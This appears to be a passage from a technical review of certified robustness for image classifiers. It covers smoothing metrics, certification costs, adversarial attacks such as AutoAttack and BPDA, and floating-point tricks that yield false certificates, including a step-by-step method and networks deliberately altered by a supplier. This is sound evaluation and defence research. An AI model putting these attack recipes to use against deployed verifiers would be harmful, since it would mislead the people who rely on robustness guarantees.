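These results show that ignoring difficult images can produce a record average, but doing so did not always lower accuracy at radius 0. At σ = 0.5, discarding difficult images without the other two changes raised certified accuracy at every radius tested, including from 65.7% to 68.4% at radius 0, where altering the noise lowered it. At σ = 1, discarding them lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5% to 46.8%. Whether a preference for easy images harms the others therefore seems to depend on the noise level and on how that preference is built into training. The researchers also accept that the field has made real progress at large radii.

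Average certified radius has influenced which methods researchers regard as the best. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised their models and claimed to set a new record. Seven of those ten based the claim on this metric, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Two replacements for a single average score have been proposed. If all models use the same α and number of copies, researchers can report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. This shows what a method can do for a radius chosen in advance, though the scores may belong to different models. If the number of copies varies, researchers can report the distribution of pA over the test images, measured with a large sample. If one model has at least as many images as another above every value of pA from 0.5 to 1, it is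 at least as good for any number of copies at the same σ. If the distributions cross, neither model is better in every respect, which a single average would hide.

### What certified accuracy leaves open

Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy, so a model with a higher score is not always more robust. On ImageNet, it is fairly certain that the smoothed model is more robust than LipNeXt, because its certified accuracy is higher than even LipNeXt's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.42, however, LipNeXt's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 55.8% to 92.7%, so the smoothed model may not be harder to attack despite its higher certified accuracy.

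Certified accuracy also excludes certificates for wrong predictions, which a user without labels cannot tell from certificates for correct ones. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70.06% of images, but only 56.08% were both certified and correct, so about a fifth of the certificates were for wrong predictions.

The percentage also does not show which images fail. A score of 60% could mean that the model certifies six in ten images from every class, or all images from six classes and none from the other four. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a good overall score but never learns to recognise certain difficult faces.

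### Training costs

Lipschitz networks need the least computation to run, but they require special training. On ImageNet, the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per epoch on a machine with eight H100 processors. BRONet took 10.5 minutes, although it has less than a tenth as many parameters. Much of the difference comes from number formats. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which Hu and colleagues say take about as much computation as 64-bit arithmetic. LiResNet, the older Lipschitz network in the comparison at radius 0.14, needed 32-bit numbers because its training sometimes failed with 16-bit ones.

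Denoised smoothing can use existing models without any training. Adding the noise selector of Dual Randomized Smoothing took about 19.5 hours on one RTX 4090 graphics processor for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet it took about 5,900 processor-hours. More than 90% of this was spent estimating the certified radius of each training image at each noise level, even though Sun and colleagues used only 100 noisy copies per estimate.

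In tests on CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the training images made little difference to the result. If the same is true on ImageNet, most of the computation is avoidable.

### Time per certificate

The following running times are averages per image. Lin and colleagues measured the first five and Sun and colleagues the last two.

| Smoothed model | Dataset | Noisy copies | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
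| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | A100, a data-centre processor | 9.8 s |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 100,000 | A100 | 123.5 s |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras | 91.8 s |
| SqueezeNet | CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | Jetson Orin Nano | 33.3 s |
| SqueezeNet | CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | Raspberry Pi 4 | 690.9 s |
| Diffusion model and vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | RTX 4090 | 14.07 s |
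| Dual Randomized Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 per stage | RTX 4090 | 22.58 s |

Researchers test on so few images because certification takes so long. At 123.5 seconds per image, one A100 would take about 71 days to certify all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, and 17 hours to certify 500. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the Lipschitz networks of Leino and colleagues took less than half a second.

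A large denoiser increases the computation needed for each noisy copy. The system with a diffusion model took about 1.4 milliseconds per copy, compared with about 0.1 for the ResNet-110, although the hardware was different. Denoised smoothing therefore achieves its higher certified accuracy partly by using more computation per copy.

A certifier can make smoothing faster without weakening the guarantee by stopping sampling once it has enough evidence. Ordinary confidence bounds are not valid if the certifier keeps checking them and stops at a favourable moment. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, so the certifier may stop at any time. In tests by Lin and colleagues, such a method reduced the time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point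 of ordinary sampling at most radii.

Branch-and-bound times are much less predictable. Mao and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. If every CIFAR-10 test image used the full time, checking them one after another would take 116 days. Networks trained for certification avoid most of this computing time because fast bounds are enough to decide many of their images.

### Prediction, memory and parallel computing

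Smoothing also takes more computation when the user wants only a class, without a certificate. A deterministically certified network runs once per prediction, while a smoothed classifier runs on 100 noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. Dual Randomized Smoothing requires two votes.

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of the largest LipNeXt take up about 4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.7 gigabytes for the 857-million-parameter smoothing system. Smoothing must also store activations for a batch of noisy copies. Using smaller batches reduces this memory but takes longer. Linear relaxation needs more memory as layers get wider. Expressing 10,000 neurons in terms of 10,000 neurons in an earlier layer takes 100 million coefficients, or about 400 megabytes per image at 32 bits each.

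Smoothing is easy to run in parallel because each noisy copy can be processed independently. A hundred A100s could in principle reduce the 123.5 seconds for an ImageNet certificate to just over one second, but the total computation would stay the same. Small devices have few processors to share the work, so the same ResNet-110 takes more than nine times as long on the Jetson as on the A100. Branch-and-bound can also process many parts at once, but nobody knows in advance how many parts a proof will need.

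For a service that receives a million ImageNet-sized pictures a day, the measured times imply that one A100 could make all the unsmoothed predictions in about 20 minutes. Voting with 100 copies of each picture would require one and a half A100s running all day, and certifying every picture with 100,000 copies would require about 1,430.

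## Attack experiments and the gap to certified accuracy

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the leading network on the main public leaderboard keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, while the best certified accuracy is 35.84%. Most of this difference arises because the two scores come from very different networks. On a single network, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be under one percentage point or over fifty, depending on how researchers trained the network and how much effort they put into the proof.

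### How an attack searches

Most attack tests build on projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss that is high when the network is wrong, computes its gradient with respect to the image, and repeats the step

x ← P(x + η·sign(gradient)).

Here η is the step size, and P replaces any colour value outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed value. The attack succeeds if the network misclassifies any image along the way.

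PGD can fail on a network that is easy to fool. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) trace many failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss vanishes as p approaches 1. Suppose the correct class has a score of 10 and its only rival has 5. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no decision, but the rival's probability falls to about e^(−500), which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then zero, and PGD cannot update the input. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every colour value. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

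Their own loss divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and halves them if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it returns to the best image found so far.

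Across 43 defended networks, average accuracy was 54.84% under the most effective fixed-step PGD with the usual loss and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the new loss, so about six points of apparent robustness came from the attack's settings.

### The AutoAttack ensemble

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

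1. Auto-PGD with the usual loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at a particular wrong class, for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that makes the network wrong, also with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's outputs, with 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack gives the user nothing to tune, so a defence's designers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

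### Attacks designed for one defence

Researchers design an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to circumvent thirteen defences from leading conferences, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. The original tests had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence, or had maximised a loss that could rise without bringing the image any closer to a wrong answer.

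One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the output can change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. Attackers can handle such layers with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real layer forwards but substitutes a smooth function with similar outputs when computing the gradient. If the layer is meant to remove noise from the image, the identity function often works as the substitute.

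### The leaderboard

RobustBench ranks defended networks by their accuracy under attack. Every entry has an AutoAttack score, and outside researchers can submit stronger attacks, which lower the entry's "best known" score. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only networks with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the prediction. In their view, defences that break these rules, except those with a proof, mostly make gradient attacks harder without making the network more robust.

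The CIFAR-10 leader is WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network trained partly on 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the leader is MIMIR Swin-L, a transformer with 78.62% accuracy on unaltered images and 59.68% under attack. It leads the next network by 0.12 points, or six images if both scores come from the 5,000 images in the benchmark's example command.

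The smoothing certificates for ImageNet do not extend to this radius. An ℓ∞ change of 4/255 to a 224 × 224 colour image can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1, but smoothing at σ = 1 with 10,000 noisy copies cannot certify an ℓ2 radius above 3.2.

The leaderboard is also ageing. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that its most recent model dates from 2024, so stronger networks may exist elsewhere.

### One hundred test images

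Suppose researchers test one network on 100 images, first with an attack and then with a fast certifier. They then run a complete verifier, with a time limit, on the images that neither method settled. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | After attack and fast certifier | After complete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any attack | 12 | 12 |
| Broken by an alteration | 28 | 31 |
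| Undecided | 25 | 8 |
| Correct and certified | 35 | 49 |

At first, clean accuracy is 88%, accuracy under attack is 60% and certified accuracy is 35%. True robust accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 60%, and the 25 undecided images account for the gap.

The verifier proves 14 of the 25 inputs robust, so the fast bounds were too loose for these and caused at least 14 points of the original gap. It finds adversarial examples for three others, so examples the attack missed caused at least three points. It runs out of time on the remaining eight, which leaves true robust accuracy between 49% and 57%. Determining whether loose bounds or missed attacks caused the last eight points requires a better verifier or a better attack.

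### The gap on a single network

Networks trained for certification have a very small gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. One such network on RobustBench, from 2020, has 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy. The gap is 40 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which are neither successfully attacked nor certified. The network that Melis and colleagues trained for certification leaves 85 such images. Loose bounds and missed attacks can together affect only these images.

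Adversarially trained networks are harder to analyse. According to Li and colleagues, complete verifiers can prove high robustness for small networks of this kind, while most incomplete verifiers cannot. One example is a small digit classifier that Salman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples. It misclassified 15.86% of the images, either unperturbed or under attack. A fast relaxation failed to prove 71.34% robust, which leaves a gap of 55.5 percentage points. The exact verifier proved another 37.0% of the images robust, and the remaining 18.5% were still undecided after up to an hour each.

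Loose bounds therefore caused at least two thirds of that gap. If all of the undecided images are robust, loose bounds caused the remaining third too. If they are all vulnerable, the attack missed more adversarial examples than it found. Both extremes seem unlikely, but the experiment cannot rule out either.

Even this rough division cannot be made for Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, because their complete verifier could not prove any image robust in a small trial.

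Attacks can also miss adversarial inputs. Gowal and colleagues' complete search found one for a handwritten "eight" after a gradient attack had failed. Weak attacks can inflate the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks as well. RobustBench lists one such network with an accuracy of 58% as reported in its own paper and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

### The gap between networks

The 38-point gap between the leaderboard's best score and the best certified score combines several effects. Melis and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one adversarially and one for certification, so some of these effects can be separated.

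| Network and measurement on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard leader, under attack | 73.71% | |
| Small adversarially trained network, under attack | 41.99% | 31.7 points |
| Same design with certified training, under attack | 36.69% | 5.3 points |
| Same network as above, certified | 35.84% | 0.9 points |

The last row is the only one in which a proof replaces an attack, and it accounts for less than a point of the gap. Switching from adversarial to certified training accounts for about five points. Nearly all the rest comes from the leading model's size, training data and training method.

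Training data can make a large difference. RobustBench lists one WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data at 57.14% and a later one trained with 50 million synthetic images at 70.69%, although some of that gain may come from better training methods.

The 31.7-point gap is partly due to certification, which restricts researchers to small networks. Interval bounds widen from layer to layer, so researchers cannot simply apply certified training to a network as deep as the leader and expect a useful result.

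Clean accuracy shows the same order. Bunzel compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy, by an average of 7.9 points for the 41 CIFAR-10 networks with an exact match at this radius and 8.5 points for the 30 on ImageNet. In Melis and colleagues' pair, certified training lowered clean accuracy by another 20 points, and this loss also limits how high the certified score can go.

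### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

A smoothed classifier answers by majority vote over noisy copies, so an attacker has to shift the vote. Fooling the base classifier on one noisy copy achieves nothing if the other copies still give the right answer. The gradient on a single copy reflects the noise in that copy as much as the image itself. Tramèr and colleagues describe the standard remedy, expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over n independent draws:

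gradient ≈ (1/n)·(sum of the gradients on n noisy copies).

Averaging mostly cancels directions that help on only a few copies and keeps those that help on most. The random part of the average over n copies shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using 100 copies reduces it to a tenth but takes 100 times as much computation. A 100-step attack then needs 10,000 forward and backward runs for one image, about as much work as many smoothing certificates take.

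The vote is a count and has no useful gradient, so the attacker usually works with the base classifier's probabilities. These can move towards a wrong class without any copy changing its vote. An attack that averages over too few copies will make the smoothed classifier look more robust than it is. Checking for success with too few copies makes it look less robust, because a vote that is wrong by chance can be counted as a successful attack.

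Cohen and colleagues ran an attack of this kind on a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each correctly classified image with a certified radius R, they searched for an adversarial example within 1.5R and then within 2R. They found one for 17% of the images within 1.5R and 53% within 2R, so the attack often failed even when it could search beyond the certified radius.

If the classifier had a flat boundary, attacks would start to succeed just outside R. The images on which the attack failed therefore suggest that many certificates are too small, though the attack probably missed adversarial examples for some of them. For 53% of the images, the attack found an adversarial example less than twice the certified radius away, so no method could have doubled those certificates.

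*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which leaves the certified ball by making larger changes that are still hard to see, and obtains a certificate for the wrong class.

### Leaderboard scores that later fell

The gap may exist because certificates underestimate robustness or because attack tests overestimate it. The leaderboard's history gives some support to both explanations.

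The clearest recent case for the second reading is *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds an operator to networks that are already adversarially trained. When an internal feature is close to its average, the operator replaces it with that average, which removes small changes in the feature and their gradient. *MeanSparse* claimed record AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) at radius 8/255, and on ImageNet at radius 4/255.

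| Original network | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Best known attack, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, RobustBench attributes the lower scores to Auto-PGD with BPDA. In all four cases, the network with MeanSparse scored lower than the network MeanSparse was meant to improve, so the apparent gain arose because AutoAttack handled the operator poorly. In July 2026, Bunzel still ranked MeanSparse first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by its old AutoAttack scores.

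Other entries' scores fell further. A network with a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers also tried adversarial examples made for the simpler network it was based on. The simpler network's best known score is 66.56%. A k-winners-take-all network dropped from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD. Tramèr and colleagues reduced a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

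Scores for plain adversarially trained networks have been much more stable. A further attack, MALT, lowered the top CIFAR-100 score from 42.67% to 42.66%. An additional attack with multiple targets lowered several CIFAR-10 scores by 0.01 to 0.13 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack with a different design, matches AutoAttack on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a network trained with a fast form of adversarial training kept 50.45% accuracy under Auto-PGD, and the other attacks in AutoAttack did not lower it further.

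The likelier explanation therefore depends on the network. For a plain adversarially trained network, loose bounds probably explain most of the gap, since years of new attacks have barely changed the scores and complete verifiers prove many more images robust on networks small enough for them to handle. The score of a new defence with an unusual component deserves more suspicion, because AutoAttack has repeatedly overestimated the robustness of such defences by several points. Even stable scores are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the attacks that agree follow gradients and could all miss the same adversarial examples. A score can also be stable because nobody has tried hard to lower it.

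### What a failed attack can show

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that image, because anyone can run the network on the altered version and check that the answer is wrong and the change is within the allowed radius. If an attack fails, such an altered image may still exist, since the attack was only one search with limited computation.

AutoAttack's settings amount to roughly 6,900 search steps and queries per CIFAR-10 image, which cover a tiny fraction of the altered versions in the allowed set. Such a sparse search is informative only if the gradients, or the random changes that Square Attack tries, lead towards adversarial examples where they exist. The gradients are probably misleading if a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient attack with full access, or if extra restarts keep lowering the score. Passing these checks makes a score more credible,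 but it is still not a lower bound on robust accuracy.

The size of the error in an attack test is also unknown. For randomised certificates, α limits the chance of a false certificate because the certifier draws its own samples from a known distribution. Attack tests have no such limit because future attacks do not come from a known distribution. Testing on 10,000 images instead of 1,000 gives a more precise estimate of how often the same attack succeeds, but not of how often a better one would.

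A network that withstands an attack with full access to it can still fail against an attack with less access. In the neural ODE case, adversarial examples made on a different network caused the defended network to misclassify images on which AutoAttack, with full access, had failed.

Failed attacks are still useful because they show that an attacker would need better tools than the standard ones to fool the network on the surviving images.

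## Tests of certifier software for false certificates

Researchers have exploited rounding in computer arithmetic to obtain false certificates from certifiers whose mathematics is correct. Most of these cases require a carefully chosen input or a network that an attacker has altered. Verifiers have also given wrong answers on ordinary test problems in the annual verifier competition.

### How rounding breaks a proof

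Neural networks often run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 therefore comes to 0 if the program works from left to right, and to 1 if it subtracts 100,000,000 from itself before adding 1. Different processors and software libraries add the terms of a layer in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

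A certificate can be false because the certifier rounded a radius or a bound up to a value larger than the mathematics supports. It can also be false because the certifier analysed an ideal network that never rounds, while the deployed network does. Suppose the smallest ideal margin in the perturbation set is 0.0000001 and rounding can shift the deployed network's margin by 0.000001. The proof is correct for the ideal network, but the deployed one may change its answer, perhaps on one machine and not on another.

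### False certificates from a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that expresses the robustness question as a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi. They trained robust networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and ran them with five implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. All five compute the same formula, but their outputs usually differed slightly after a single layer. Changing one input value by less than a millionth made the scores fluctuate irregularly even though no ReLU switched on or off, so the cause was accumulated rounding error.

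The attack has three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier can only just certify it, so that reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth of the original would make it fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed alteration with the smallest margin, which is now barely above zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of the altered image, keeping it within the perturbation set, until rounding error pushes the margin below zero.

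Jia and Rinard constructed false certificates for each version of the convolution. Each version needs its own search because its rounding errors follow a different pattern. The attacker also has to choose the brightness, so the experiment does not show that certificates for ordinary test images are often false.

An attacker who can choose the network as well as the input has an easier task. Jia and Rinard designed networks for which CROWN, the linear-relaxation method, gave wrong results. This could matter to an organisation that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a supplier's network.

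### Searching at the edge of the certified radius

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, attacked unmodified models on unmodified inputs. A linear classifier that returns the sign of w·x + b has an exact certified radius of |w·x + b|/‖w‖, but a program may round this value up. The attack moves from the input straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then tries many floating-point numbers around the end point. Trying all of them is infeasible, because one coordinate can take about 131,000 64-bit values between 10 and 10 + 2⁻³². For a ReLU network, the attack treats the model as linear near the current point, takes a small step and recalculates the direction.

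Computing the length of the alteration also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues used two threat models. In the weak model, an attack succeeds if ordinary software computes a length no greater than the certified radius. In the strong model, it succeeds only if a guaranteed upper bound on the true length is no greater than the radius.

Under the weak model, the attack succeeded in over 50% of cases on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier for handwritten digits, and up to 15% on a digit-recognising neural network that a bound-propagation verifier had certified. Success rates under the strong model were lower but above zero, so some of the successes under the weak model may reflect an alteration that was really slightly too long.

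These attacks can exploit errors too small to matter much to most users, such as one in the thirteenth decimal place of a radius. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not a sound remedy, because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues found exploitable errors ranging from 10⁻¹³ to 10³ and could still attack some radii after reducing them by 0.1.

One proposed alternative is interval arithmetic with outward rounding. The program keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, and reports the lower limit of the radius. For example, 0.7/√2 is about 0.49497. Ordinary rounding to three decimals gives 0.495, which is too large, while outward rounding gives a safe lower limit of 0.494. Each operation must produce two results, and the gap between the limits grows over long calculations. PyRAT, a verifier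 that uses this kind of arithmetic, still finished third in two successive competitions.

### An exact certifier and a network that rounds

Outward rounding in the certifier does not account for rounding in the deployed network. Tobler and colleagues built a Lipschitz certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the proof applies only if the network does not round. Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, so their slack might absorb the network's rounding errors.

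Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. Their radii were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, similar searches found false certificates at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009. At the standard test radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack in 32-bit arithmetic found no false certificate for any ordinary test image.

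The result changed when Murray altered the networks. He added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel and leave the Lipschitz constants unchanged. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the original information before the subtraction.

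The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3, and Murray's attack refuted 24 of these certificates. After similar changes to classifiers for clothing images and CIFAR-10, the attack refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. These are minimum numbers because the attack may have missed some false certificates. A user who checked only accuracy and certified accuracy would have little reason to suspect the altered networks.

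### A check that allows for the network's rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's correction keeps the constant L for the ideal margin and subtracts the possible rounding errors separately. It certifies an input x at radius ε if, for every rival class,

(computed margin at x) − L·ε − E(x) − E(ball) > 0.

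E(x) bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E(ball) bounds it at every input within ε of x. Both are necessary because the computed margin at x may be too high by up to E(x), the ideal margin may fall by up to L·ε between x and an altered input, and the computed margin at the altered input may be too low by up to E(ball).

The certifier finds these limits layer by layer. It multiplies the previous layer's error limit by the most the current layer can amplify an error, then adds the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the activations. It also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

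The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments and certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii. The table shows how much the correction lowered certified accuracy on unaltered networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured differences to tighten the limits.

| Dataset | No allowance for network rounding | Corrected check | Corrected check with measurements |
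|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing images | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The error limits grow with the length of the input vector, which averages about 207 times the test radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on the handwritten characters. The networks for these two datasets have the same architecture, so network size does not explain the larger loss on CIFAR-10. That loss does not mean that half of the original certificates were false.

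The correction adds little computing time. Certifying an image took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a calculation that took 5 to 91 seconds for each image network. The corresponding calculation with exact fractions takes tens of hours on CIFAR-10. Per-layer methods can lose much more accuracy when they allow for rounding. In Murray's test of GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though the test counted only part of the 32-bit rounding error.

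The proof covers fully connected networks with activations such as ReLU, running under standard rounding rules. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq. He tested and audited the certifier, which is about 2,000 lines of Python, but did not formally verify it.

### The 2025 verifier competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares many verifiers on the same problems, which can expose faults in any of them. Each problem consists of a network, a property such as robustness at one image, and a time limit. The proposers of each benchmark set its time limits, which can total at most six hours, for example 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. The organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost.

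A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. One wrong answer therefore cancels fifteen correct ones, and guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

For most problems, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. A tool that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. If a tool claims that the property holds, the organisers count the answer as correct unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample.

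In 2025, eight teams entered the competition and one withdrew. The organisers found that some of the tools' counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one under a strict rule and one under a tolerant rule. The strict rule accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property on the organisers' machine with no tolerance, while the tolerant rule allows it to miss by up to 0.000001. The table covers the 16 benchmarks of the main track, and its counts of wrong answers include claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

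| Tool | Score, strict | Solved, strict | Wrong, strict | Score, tolerant | Solved, tolerant | Wrong, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 1600.0 | 2,575 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 1360.1 | 2,425 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 1218.5 | 2,090 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 954.6 | 1,854 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 697.3 | 1,082 | 19 |
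| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 740.8 | 1,596 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 529.0 | 1,057 | 437 |

The tolerant rule reclassified 433 answers from correct to wrong and made NNV and nnenum swap places. All 433 answers were that a property holds, and 382 of them came from SobolBox. This tool samples the network's outputs and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The strict rule still counted 1,122 of them as correct, so a tool can score well on this kind of problem without proving anything.

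Ladner and colleagues, reporting on the 2026 competition, point out that a tolerance can change the problem. A property may hold exactly while its relaxed version fails, so a proof and a counterexample accepted under the tolerant rule can both be correct. The 19 NNV answers counted as wrong under this rule are therefore not necessarily false proofs.

α,β-CROWN has the strongest record of the seven tools. It had the highest score on every benchmark under the tolerant rule, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of its 1,493 claims that a property holds. The lack of counterexamples is good evidence against frequent errors, but it depends on the other tools' ability to find them. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN assumes exact arithmetic in the network and in its own calculations, so its proofs do not rule out errors caused by rounding.

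### Benchmarks with known answers

Two of the competition's benchmarks avoid this dependence because their designers know the answers. In SoundnessBench, which the developers of α,β-CROWN proposed, every problem has a counterexample, and the designers hid some of these where standard gradient attacks are unlikely to find them. A tool that reports that a property holds in this benchmark probably has a fault. SAT ReLU turns 100 random logical formulas with 2 to 100 variables into networks. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, which corresponds to a violated property, so they test for false proofs. The other half are unsatisfiable, so they test for false counterexamples.

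A tool can pass such tests without solving any problems, because a timeout counts as neither right nor wrong. The networks also contain only common operations such as convolutions and ReLUs, so the tests would not detect a faulty rule for attention layers. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark does not make up for this, because its proposers removed almost all problems for which attacks had found adversarial examples.

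Eleven teams entered the July 2026 competition, where Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT finished directly behind α,β-CROWN. The organisers replaced both earlier rules for counterexamples. The altered input must now satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot be used to mark another tool's answer wrong. Most of the 433 answers that the tolerant rule reclassified in 2025 would probably have avoided a penalty under the new rule.

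Ordinary programming faults can affect results too. Agate, which finished last, had a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Vibecheck's developers built the verifier in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and describe it as "vibe-coded". Vibecheck's second place is evidence that it solves many problems, but the scoring cannot rule out rare faults in its code that lead to false proofs.

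### Noise that reveals the input

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of rounding inside the network, as long as the certified and deployed programs are the same, because its theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that rounds. But the theorem assumes true Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a program's noise values are always multiples of 0.01. If a colour value is 0.500, every noisy copy has a 0 in the third decimal place, and if it is 0.503, every copy has a 3 there. A base classifier could return "cat" when this digit is 0 and "dog" when it is 3. With 100,000 noisy copies of the 0.500 input, every vote would be for "cat", and the certifier would report a radius of 3.81σ, although the prediction changes at a distance of 0.003.

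Real noise has much finer steps, and an ordinary network is unlikely to rely on such digits by accident, but a malicious supplier could design one that does. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein have studied this weakness of smoothing in floating-point arithmetic.

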